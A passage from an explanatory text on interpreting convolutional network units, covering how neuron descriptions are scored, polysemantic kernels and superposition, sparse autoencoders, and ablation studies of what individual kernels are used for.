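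LINE's search favours narrow descriptions because it picks the one with the highest average activation. Suppose drawings of lemons gave kernel 300 an average activation of 9, and drawings of round yellow objects gave 7 because some were pale or oddly shaped. LINE would return "lemon". Its summary step can propose the broader phrase, but that phrase would still need the highest average activation to be chosen. In the weightlifting example, the summary "table-based exercise" scored lower and was not chosen. Zaigrajew and colleagues also warn that when a unit responds to several unrelated things, the loop may explore only one of them.

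Agent-based systems give the language model more freedom. MAIA (2024) and its successor OpenMAIA (2025), which uses open-source models, give a model that handles both text and images the tools to find photographs that strongly activate a kernel, generate new ones and edit them. An agent could in principle remove the felt from a tennis ball in a photograph and check whether kernel 300 stays active. Zaigrajew and colleagues object that such systems are large and are themselves hard to interpret, and argue that a simple loop is easier to inspect.

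### Precision and recall for a unit that detects pets

AUC and correlation disagree about Describe-and-Dissect, so how a program is judged depends on the measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures from earlier studies and standard statistics. It expresses almost every existing evaluation in a common form, called NeuronEval, in which a measure computes a score from two lists. One list gives the unit's activation on each image, and the other gives how well each image fits the description.

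Their example has six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active on the first three, so the right description is "pet". Two fractions show how other descriptions go wrong:

- *Recall* is the fraction of the images activating the unit that fit the description.
- *Precision* is the fraction of the images fitting the description that activate the unit.

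Some papers swap these two names because they treat the unit as a detector that predicts the label, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 = 0.67 | 2 of 2 = 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 = 0.33 | 1 of 1 = 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 = 1 | 3 of 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 = 1 | 3 of 6 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

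Recall measures only how complete a label is, so it gives "animal" a perfect score even though the unit does not respond to half the animals. Precision measures only how specific a label is, so it gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores even though each leaves out some of the pets. IoU penalizes both errors, so it is the only one of the three that scores "pet" above every other label.

The usual way to check a description is to show people the images that activate a kernel most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall. For kernel 300, "round object" would fit every lemon and tennis ball that people saw. Wheels, plates and red balls would refute that description, but they don't activate the kernel, so they wouldn't appear in the test even if it included more of the top images.

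Bau and colleagues' check with human raters was of this kind, so their 71% doesn't measure how many of the accepted labels were too general. The IoU score used to choose those labels does penalise generality. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) redesigned the human test to estimate how well a description fits activations over all images. Rating that many images is expensive, but a statistical method for combining people's answers cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about five.

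### Deleting and adding labels at random

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested whether each measure's score changes when a good description is made worse, an approach similar to Adebayo and colleagues' checks for saliency maps. Their missing-labels test takes the list of images that fit the correct description and deletes each entry with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. Their extra-labels test adds random images until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a description that is too general.

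A good measure should give a lower score after either change. The researchers put all the measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted the units for which the score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a measure's score had to fall by that much for more than 90% of units in both tests. The same requirement applied to real units from image and language networks and to imaginary units that matched a concept perfectly.

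These are some of the results for real units:

| Measure | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
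| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

Only those five of the 18 measures passed. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. The F1-score is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low, and it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall for every possible cut-off. Two other measures gave borderline results, including the pointwise mutual information that MILAN uses, which passed with some settings and failed with others.

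### Why rare concepts break most measures

Many of the failing measures work well when a unit is active on a large share of the images. The table uses an example with 10,000 images and a unit whose activation is 1 on every image that fits the description and 0 on the others. It shows how a perfect score of 1 changes when the number of images labeled as fitting the description doubles (extra labels) or halves (missing labels). AUC is the probability that an active image fits the description better than an inactive one, with ties counting half.

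| Measure and change | Unit active on 1,000 images | Unit active on 10 images |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, extra labels | 0.944 | 0.9995 |
| Difference in mean activation, missing labels | 0.947 | 0.9995 |
| IoU, either change | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last column, half of the 20 images on the longer list do not activate the unit, but the AUC hardly changes because it compares the active images with all 9,990 inactive ones, and the description correctly excludes 9,980 of those. Accuracy has the same weakness. IoU leaves out the images that neither fit the description nor activate the unit, so adding thousands of them doesn't change the score.

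This matters for hidden kernels because many of them respond strongly to only a few images. It also affects the results in the previous section, because Oikarinen and colleagues classify the task in which Zimmermann and colleagues had people choose between two photographs as a form of AUC. A high score on that task is therefore weak evidence that people had a specific enough idea of the kernel.

The choice of images can also make a good measure unreliable. To save effort, some studies calculate the correlation on a sample that is half strongly activating images and half random ones. With 25 of each, the share of units for which correlation detected the extra labels fell from 99.9% to 60.3%. Most of the wrongly labelled images don't activate the unit, so they can enter the sample only through the random half, and 25 random images are unlikely to include any of them if the concept is rare.

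Benchmarks that generate their own images have the opposite bias. They count the images generated from a description as fitting it and ordinary photographs as not fitting it, even though some of those photographs may contain the same thing, so the labels are incomplete. Researchers who use generated images tend to choose measures that missing labels hardly affect, but for the same reason those measures can't detect descriptions that are too narrow. In *CoSy*, both the AUC, which swaps the roles of the two lists, and the difference in mean activation fail the missing-labels test. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this and added the correlation partly for that reason. Many of LINE's descriptions could be too narrow, like "lemon" for kernel 300, despite its AUC of 0.95.

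Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using the drawings to measure precision, measuring recall separately on existing images, and combining the two.

### Units whose meaning is known

A second comparison used units whose correct descriptions were known, such as the class scores in a network's last layer. The researchers scored every pairing of a unit with a description and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. A result of 1 means every correct pairing scored higher than every incorrect one, and random guessing gives a result near 0.

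The measures that passed the first tests also scored highest in this one. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1-score and IoU, both at 0.81. Precision scored 0.80, but recall scored only 0.67 and correlation on the half-and-half sample only 0.66.

Correlation and cosine similarity may have an advantage over IoU because they use the full range of activations. IoU needs a threshold that divides activations into active and inactive, and one threshold is unlikely to suit every unit. However, adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations changes its cosine similarity score, so correlation is the safest single choice among the measures tested.

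But training gives a class score its meaning, whereas kernel 300 may respond to something with no simple name. A measure that picks "golden retriever" from a list of classes might not reliably distinguish between "lemon", "yellow fruit" and "round yellow object". All three are partly right, and the list might not include the best description.

### Descriptions that fit the same images

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure. Passing shows that a measure responds to random mistakes in the labels. Errors in real descriptions are more systematic, such as using "animal" instead of "pet". The researchers therefore repeated the extra-labels test with broader categories instead of random additions, and the results were almost identical.

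A harder problem is that each measure uses only the two lists. If every round yellow object in the probing dataset is a tennis ball, "round yellow object" and "tennis ball" fit exactly the same images, so all 18 measures must give them the same score.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a description on different images from those used to write it. This catches formulas that fit one set of photographs by accident, but it can't distinguish "tennis ball" from "round yellow object" if tennis balls are the only round yellow objects in both sets.

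## What if a kernel responds to several unrelated things?

A kernel is easiest to describe in words when it responds to a single visual pattern. Kernel 300 responds to both lemons and tennis balls because they share a colour and outline, so one phrase can cover both. Other kernels are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with nothing obvious in common.

InceptionV1 has several well-known cases, including the channel whose optimised images showed cats, foxes and cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) re-examines others that had puzzled earlier researchers. They could not place channel 44 of the second convolutional layer when they tried to sort that layer's channels into categories. Channel 359 of a later layer, mixed3b, responds to curves in two very different orientations.

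Suppose a kernel responds equally to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If we rate the photographs that activate it most strongly by how much each looks like a cat and how much like a car, half score (1, 0) and half score (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which matches none of the photographs.

Averaging similarities causes the same problem. A new photograph of a cat might have similarities of 0.9 to the cats and 0.1 to the cars, which average to 0.5. A photograph of a dog by a road might have a similarity of 0.5 to both, which gives the same average even if the kernel doesn't respond to the photograph. The Machine Interpretability Score averages over reference images in this way.

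A small sample can also miss one of the things a kernel responds to. If cars make up a fifth of the photographs that strongly activate a kernel, nine photographs drawn at random from that group will include no car about 13% of the time.

### Three features in two channels

The usual explanation for polysemantic channels is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has channels. Each feature has its own pattern of activation across the channels, called a direction, and these directions overlap.

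Suppose a layer has only two channels but represents cats, cars and lemons. These are the activations at one position:

| What is there | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Lemon | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car together | 1 | 1 |

Channel 1 responds to cats and lemons, and channel 2 to cars and lemons, so both are polysemantic. But when only one of the three is present, the two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, together identify it. The next layer can detect cats by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1-a_2)$, which is 1 for the cat and 0 for the car and the lemon. Subtracting that result from $a_1$ gives 1 only for the lemon.

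This fails when a cat and a car appear together, because they produce the same activations as a lemon. The ambiguity matters less when the features are rare. If each appears independently at 1% of positions, activations of (1, 1) mean a lemon 99 times out of 100. If each appears at half of all positions, (1, 1) is equally likely to mean a lemon or a cat with a car. Superposition therefore works better for sparse features, which are absent most of the time.

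The example also shows why a polysemantic kernel is not necessarily a defect. The network can still tell lemons from cats, but only by using both channels, so a researcher who studies only channel 1 sees an arbitrary mixture.

### Is a single channel the right unit?

If features correspond to directions in activation space, a channel is one direction among many and may be no more likely than the others to have a meaning. Szegedy and colleagues argued in 2013 that individual high-level units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them.

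Bau and colleagues tested this claim with Network Dissection, using the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They applied a random rotation to the layer, which replaces each channel with a weighted combination of all 256 while keeping every distance and angle between activation patterns the same. Rotating a layer with one channel for cats and one for cars by 45 degrees, for example, gives these two new units:

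$$
\frac{\text{cats}+\text{cars}}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\text{cars}-\text{cats}}{\sqrt2}
$$

The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the rotated network classifies every image exactly as before. But the number of different labels that matched at least one unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If all directions were equally interpretable, the rotation should have left the number of interpretable units roughly unchanged.

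The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different measures. Szegedy and colleagues judged directions by looking at the images that excited them most. Such images can look alike even for a meaningless direction, which is why kernels with random weights scored above chance in Zimmermann and colleagues' study. Bau and colleagues required the active regions to overlap with labelled regions across a whole dataset, which is less likely to happen by chance. They also counted distinct labels, so their count would fall if many rotated units matched the same few labels. This could explain some of the 80% drop.

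The rotation experiment is good evidence that channels are better than random directions in this network, but it doesn't show that they are the best directions available. A random direction in a layer of 256 channels is nearly perpendicular to any particular feature, with a typical cosine of about 1/16, so it mixes small amounts of many features. A channel could mix far fewer features and still respond to two or three unrelated things.

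### Splitting a kernel by what drives it

One way to separate a kernel's features is to look at which channels in the layer below activate it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that each feature of a polysemantic kernel depends on a different group of lower channels, which they call a circuit. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the 100 images that most excite the kernel.
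2. For each image, calculate how much each channel in the layer below contributed to the kernel's activation. This is the lower channel's activation multiplied by the gradient of the kernel's activation with respect to it.
3. Sort the 100 lists of contributions into a chosen number of clusters, usually two. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" unit.
4. For any new image, calculate the contributions and assign the image to the nearest cluster.

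An earlier method clustered the activations of the kernel's own layer instead. The trouble with activations is that they depend on everything in the photograph, including things the kernel ignores. A small example shows the difference. The kernel below has a weight of 2 for fur, 3 for wheels and 0 for sky:

| Photograph | Activations for fur, wheels, sky | Contributions to the kernel |
|---|---|---|
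| Dog indoors | 4, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Dog on a beach | 4, 0, 9 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Car on a road | 0, 3, 9 | 0, 9, 0 |

The activations for the dog on the beach are closer to those for the car (a distance of 5) than to those for the other dog (a distance of 9), because both outdoor photographs contain sky. The contributions for the two dogs are identical. Dreyer and colleagues found a real case in a unit that responded to vegetation on the horizon, where clustering by activations was affected by whether the photograph also contained aeroplanes or boats.

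The method was applied to the layer before the class scores in three ResNets trained on ImageNet. In ResNet-50, one unit responded to printed letters and orcas, and another to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. The method separated the two kinds of image in each case. A few hundred of the layer's 2,048 units seemed clearly polysemantic, but most units did not become much more consistent after splitting.

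To compare methods, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit and measured the similarity between crops with CLIP. A good split should put crops that look alike in the same cluster and crops that look different in separate ones. Splitting by contributions did better on this test than splitting by activations, for all three networks and for any number of clusters from two to five. It did almost as well as clustering the crops directly by appearance.

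But a kernel can look polysemantic because nobody has spotted what its images share. One unit seemed to respond to triangular shapes, which appear in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the windmills from the dogs, although the unit was apparently responding to the same feature in both. The concepts in Mu and Andreas's formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" also had a common element, vertical rails.

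The method's assumption can also fail. A kernel that detects dogs' heads might use one group of lower channels for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and the method would then split a single feature in two. If two unrelated features excite the same lower channels, the method would not separate them. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, as with Nguyen and colleagues' facets, so the method divides even a kernel with only one feature.

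Splitting a kernel this way changes only how we sort its images. The next layer still receives one number from the kernel, so it needs other channels to distinguish an orca from a printed letter.

### Splitting a whole layer into directions

The sparse autoencoders that Zimmermann and colleagues scored look for features across all of a layer's channels at once. Each one approximates the list of activations at one position, $x$, with a few directions from a larger set:

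$$
x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i
$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. In the autoencoder, the encoder computes each $f_i(x)$ by applying a ReLU to a weighted sum of the activations, so $f_i(x)$ is never negative. The decoder then multiplies each $d_i$ by $f_i(x)$ and adds up the results.

Training adjusts the encoder's weights and the directions to minimise two things together, the error in the reconstruction and a penalty on the features used:

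$$
\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert
$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The network under study stays unchanged.

In the two-channel example, the penalty leads the autoencoder to learn a separate feature for the lemon. With only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can already reconstruct the lemon's activations perfectly as one cat plus one car, so a third feature would not reduce the reconstruction error. However, using both features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. Adding the direction (1, 1) lets the autoencoder use one feature instead, and because (1, 1) has a length of about 1.41, the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$.

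Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, which earlier work had studied. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as there were channels in the layer, or part of a layer, it was trained on. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, favouring those with large activations because most positions in a photograph produce small ones, often from background. To interpret a feature, Gorton looked at images from ten ranges of activation rather than judging it only by its extremes.

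The puzzling channel 44 turned out to contribute to several features, including brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrasts and stripes. Channel 376 in mixed3b had seemed to detect boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a detector for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries with the same orientation.

Curve detectors provided a more systematic check. Earlier researchers had found a family of channels in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations had no channel. Gorton showed the network artificial curves at many orientations and sizes. Some of the autoencoder's features matched the known channels, and others responded to the missing orientations. This is stronger evidence than a set of photographs that look alike, because Gorton controlled exactly how the images differed. However, the paper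 presents its results as examples and does not claim to measure how often the features are interpretable.

Features may also extend beyond the part of the network that the autoencoder is trained on. Some layers of InceptionV1 have parallel branches with kernels of different widths. Gorton first trained autoencoders on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose kernels suited it best. A later experiment on the whole mixed3b layer showed that many features were spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated on the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

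*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work with autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once, instead of penalising feature activity. It also reports examples of superposition across layers. If a feature is spread across several layers, an autoencoder trained on one of them may recover only part of it.

### More than one way to split the same activations

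Channel 359, which responds to two kinds of curve, is a natural test of whether autoencoders separate features correctly. Gorton's autoencoder split it into three features, one for each kind of curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty increased, that feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened.

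This supports the suspicion, but the answer to a question like "what is channel 359 made of?" depends partly on settings the researcher chooses. Here it changed with $\lambda$, although the network stayed the same. The researcher also chooses the number of features. An autoencoder with one lemon feature might split it into large lemons and small lemons if allowed more features, and both versions could reconstruct the activations well.

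The penalty can create a feature that the network doesn't represent separately. Suppose our two-channel layer had no lemon feature, but cats often sat on cars in the training photographs. The autoencoder could lower its penalty by adding the direction (1, 1), and a researcher would find a "cat on a car" feature. We couldn't distinguish this layer from one where (1, 1) means a single thing by looking at the activations alone. To tell them apart, we would have to show the network cats and cars separately and lemons on their own, or look at how later layers use the direction.

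### When does training give one feature per unit?

These problems would matter less if training guaranteed a particular arrangement of features. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives conditions under which it does. Its theorems concern the layer that feeds the class scores directly. They assume that each image is generated from $n$ underlying features, listed as $z$, and that the image preserves all information about those features. They also assume that the correct label probabilities come from weighted sums of the features, $W^*z$, and that training finds the best possible solution.

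The outcome depends mostly on $m$, the number of units in the layer, and $n'$, the rank of $W^*$. This rank is the number of independent combinations of features that the labels depend on. For example, if the labels depend only on "cats plus lemons" and "cars plus lemons", there are three features ($n=3$) but only two independent combinations ($n'=2$).

| Conditions | What the units represent |
|---|---|
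| $m\geq n'$ | Weighted mixtures of features, plus anything the class scores ignore |
| $m=n=n'$, with non-negative activations, low energy and further conditions on the features | One feature each |
| $m\geq n'$, with few features present at once and sufficiently distinct directions | Mixtures from which each feature can be recovered |
| $m<n'$, with features that vary freely | Usually a nonlinear distortion of the features |

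In the first case, the units' activations are $h(z)=Az+\nu(z)$. The matrix $A$ can mix the features in any proportions that preserve the information needed to predict the labels, so we should expect polysemantic units by default. The extra term $\nu(z)$ does not affect the class scores and could be anything.

Getting one feature per unit requires many more assumptions. Zhou and Klindt's proof assumes that the label comes first and determines how strong each feature tends to be. Given the label, the features are assumed to be independent and to follow exponential distributions, so they are never negative, and small values are common and large ones rare. The proof also assumes that all labels are equally likely and leave the same amount of uncertainty about the features. Finally, it assumes that the activations have a fixed total variance within classes and that, among the solutions that classify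 equally well, training picks the one with the smallest average squared activation.

Two features with a mean and variance of 1 show why these conditions discourage mixing. All three units below have a variance of 1:

| Unit | Mean | Energy (variance plus squared mean) |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ | 1.41 | 3 |
| $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 1 |

Adding two features takes more energy than using one. Subtracting them would take less, but the result is sometimes negative, and a ReLU cannot output a negative number. The single feature is therefore the lowest-energy option left. This may partly explain why Bau and colleagues found channels more interpretable than rotated combinations, since a ReLU acts on each channel separately.

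The third row of the conditions is the closest to superposition. Suppose at most $k$ features are present at once. The spark condition requires that no combination of $2k$ or fewer feature directions cancels to zero, so two different sets of $k$ features always give different activations. The directions for cats, cars and lemons meet this condition for $k=1$, because no two of them are parallel. They fail it for $k=2$, because a cat plus a car minus a lemon gives zero, which is the confusion shown in the first table.

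Zhou and Klindt present this theorem as an explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders, which slightly overstates what it shows. The theorem is about recovering the features when the matrix $A$ is known, but an autoencoder also has to learn the directions. In their simulation, which compressed 16 features into 8 dimensions, a method given the directions recovered the features almost perfectly. A method that had to learn them reached a correlation of only about 0.86 with the true features, even with one feature present at a time, and did worse with two or three.

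The theorem also leaves out the case many researchers mean by superposition, where the labels depend on more independent combinations than the layer has units. The last row of the table covers that case only for features that vary freely, and its proof doesn't apply if most features are exactly zero at any given time. The theorems therefore don't cover networks with sparse features and $m<n'$.

### How well do the theorems fit real networks?

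In simulations with five features and five units, the predicted one-to-one arrangement appeared, but slowly. Without weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, only 3 of 10 runs came close to it within a million updates. With the strongest weight decay tested, all 10 did. Some assumptions mattered less than the proof suggests. With weight decay, even units that could go negative mostly aligned with single features. However, letting the features themselves take negative values half the time almost completely eliminated the alignment.

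Nobody knows the true features of photographs, so Zhou and Klindt tested trained networks indirectly. If two networks both learn one feature per unit, a unit that responds to a single feature in one should have a close match in the other. They ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through each of four networks: VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. For every unit, they calculated the Machine Interpretability Score and the strongest correlation between its activations and those of any unit in another network. Units with higher scores tended to have closer matches for all twelve ordered pairs of networks. The same comparison between neurons in two macaques showed a similar trend, but neither correlation was statistically significant (0.158 and 0.135).

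The result for image networks gives little evidence about which theorem applies. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the labels can depend on at most 999 independent combinations of features. The theorem that gives one feature per unit requires the number of units to equal the number of combinations, but the ResNet-50 layer tested has 2,048 units. The VGG-19 units are in a fully connected layer, so they aren't convolutional kernels, and the theorems don't describe them because another layer lies between them and the class scores. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that many networks probably learn detectors for common colours and textures, and photographs selected using such a detector would look alike.

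The theorems give no direct guarantee either way for kernel 300, because several layers separate it from the class scores. They still show that a network doesn't have to learn tidy units to succeed, since mixtures can classify just as well.

### Do larger networks have cleaner units?

If superposition comes from a shortage of units, adding more should reduce it. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues tested this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) by counting units that recur in different networks, which they call Rosetta Neurons. Two units match if each is the other's most highly correlated partner over the same inputs. For vision, the inputs were 50,000 generated images, and the networks had between about 80 million and 5 billion weights.

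The number of shared units grew with the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many units therefore had between 3 and 5 times as many shared ones, so the fraction of units that were shared fell by half or more. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that most excited each unit, with the active regions marked. In larger networks, it found a single feature for more of the shared units and fewer of the others. In a separate check on 500 units, it was 79% accurate at identifying which new images would excite a unit, where guessing would give 50%. But the new images came from the top of each unit's response range and the bottom half, so this check has the same weakness as the tests on people that used extreme photographs.

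In their explanation, a network has too few units to give every feature its own, so the most useful features get units nearly to themselves and the rest share. If the usefulness of the $r$-th most useful feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1, the number of features with their own unit grows as $N^{1/\beta}$ for a network with $N$ units. With $\beta=2$, a network needs four times as many units to have twice as many features with their own unit. The total number of features it represents grows at least as fast as the number of units, so more and more of them have to share.

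A network could gain many clean units while its typical unit stayed just as hard to interpret or became harder. This could help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger networks were no easier to interpret on average.

It is unclear how far this applies to convolutional kernels, because all the units in the study came from transformers. One family of vision networks, DINOv3, did not show the pattern, perhaps because its training constrains the intermediate layers in an unusual way. Whether a unit counts as clean also depends on how finely we divide things into categories. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if we separate species.

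## Does knowing what excites a kernel reveal what the network uses it for?

A kernel that responds to only one kind of thing can still serve a purpose that nobody would guess from what excites it. Kernel 300, for example, helps the network recognise golden retrievers. Finding a kernel's purpose requires evidence about how its activation affects later parts of the network.

### Edge detectors that measured curvature

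Neuroscientists faced this problem decades ago. After Hubel and Wiesel discovered orientation-sensitive cells in the cat's visual system, most researchers assumed that the cells' function was to find the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, questioned this because boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer oriented bars and edges. The cells also respond more weakly to texture and gradual shading, and these weaker responses might carry useful information.

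Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out how curved a surface is from the shading in an image. The task didn't require finding edges, but the patterns of light that excited the hidden units were surprisingly similar to those that excite the cortical cells known as edge and bar detectors.

A unit that looks at three pixels in a row, with weights of −1, 2 and −1, shows how this can happen:

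| Brightness of the pixels | What they could show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | A thin bright line | 2 |
| 0.7, 1, 0.7 | A rounded surface lit from the front | 0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | A flat surface in evenly fading light | 0 |

A unit can measure how quickly the brightness gradient changes across an image. If brightness can range from 0 to 1, activation maximisation would produce a bright line for such a unit, and we would call it a bar detector. But its weaker responses to shading are a clue to the curvature of the surface. One such unit isn't enough to measure curvature, since shading also depends on the direction of the light, but a later layer could combine many of them. Another network could use the same unit to find lines.

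Lehky and Sejnowski, who coined the term "projective field", argued that we need to study a neuron's outgoing connections as well as its inputs. Some units in their network looked like edge detectors, but their outgoing connections led towards outputs that represented curvature, which showed that the network used these units to compute curvature.

### Does the network need its most selective units?

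We can also investigate a kernel's purpose by switching it off and seeing what gets worse, which researchers call ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether the units that most strongly prefer one class are also the most important. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

$$
\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}
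$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit active on only one class scores 1, and a unit equally active on every class scores 0. If a unit averages 6 on golden retrievers and 2 on the other classes, it scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues fixed each unit's activation at zero for every image and measured how much the network's error on new images increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the increase in error. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective kernels tended to increase error less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed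 no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective kernels increased error no more than removing the others.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units, or on optimised images for single units, may be misleading. They also acknowledged measuring selectivity for classes, not for features. The difference matters because four of CIFAR-10's classes are furry animals. A perfect fur detector that was equally active on those four classes and inactive on the rest would score only 0.5 for class selectivity. A kernel that responded to every class, but three times as strongly to one as to each of the others, would get the same score.

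### Damage to one class at a time

Averaging the damage from removing a kernel over all classes can hide its importance to a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recorded the damage to each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

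One kernel in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a kernel that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the kernels in that layer, removing the kernel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but overall accuracy always fell by less than 1%.

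These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Each class has the same number of test photographs, so the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class drops. A loss of 23 points on youth hostels therefore contributes only 23/365 = 0.06 points. Removing a kernel that lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on every class would reduce overall accuracy about three times as much, although no class depended heavily on that kernel. Zhou and colleagues found that, in the same network, removing more selective units tended to lower overall accuracy less but lower accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

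Looking only at the worst-affected class out of 365 exaggerates the damage, since some classes will do badly by chance. To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions and recorded the drop for the worst-affected class. Removing channels did more damage, so chance doesn't explain the result.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of kernels from the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on Places. For each class, they used the training photographs to rank the layer's 512 kernels by how much removing each one alone hurt the network's performance on that class. They then tested the network on new photographs with the groups removed, without retraining it.

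The four most important kernels for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues measured accuracy for this class on an equal mix of ski resorts and other scenes, where chance is 50%:

| Kernels left in the layer | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
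| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

A network that never predicted "ski resort" would score 50% in the middle column, so removing 20 kernels nearly eliminated the network's ability to recognize ski resorts while hardly affecting the other classes. On average across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important kernels for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, and keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

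One of these kernels can matter to many classes. If we list the 20 most important kernels for each of the 365 classes, each of the 512 kernels appears on about 14 lists on average. Bau and colleagues also found that kernels that mattered to more classes tended to match labelled concepts better. A tree detector may therefore have no single purpose, since any class whose scenes often contain trees could use it.

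### Predicting a kernel's use from what excites it

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well a kernel's responses predict its use. They trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starts, and described each kernel in the last convolutional layer by its Network Dissection scores for 1,198 labelled concepts. They then trained a simple classifier on three of the networks to predict which class's accuracy would drop most if a kernel were removed. Its predictions were correct for 38.7% of the kernels in the other two networks.

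This is far better than picking one of 365 classes at random, so a kernel's inputs provide evidence about its use. Some of the mistakes were probably near misses, such as choosing "bedroom" for a kernel that mattered slightly more to youth hostels. But the classifier had learned from three networks in which the researchers had already removed each kernel and measured the damage. Someone with only a description of what excites a kernel would probably do worse.

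A much cruder measure, the sum of the absolute values of a kernel's incoming weights, was related to both the overall damage and the damage to the worst-affected class. This sum doesn't show what the kernel detects, so using it to identify important kernels doesn't make them easier to explain.

### Necessary for what?

Recent studies seem to conflict on whether units that respond to faces, bodies or scenes are necessary. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, compared these units in 36 trained networks with brain regions that have the same preferences. They point out that a unit can count as face-selective if it responds only to faces, or if it responds to many things but slightly more to faces.

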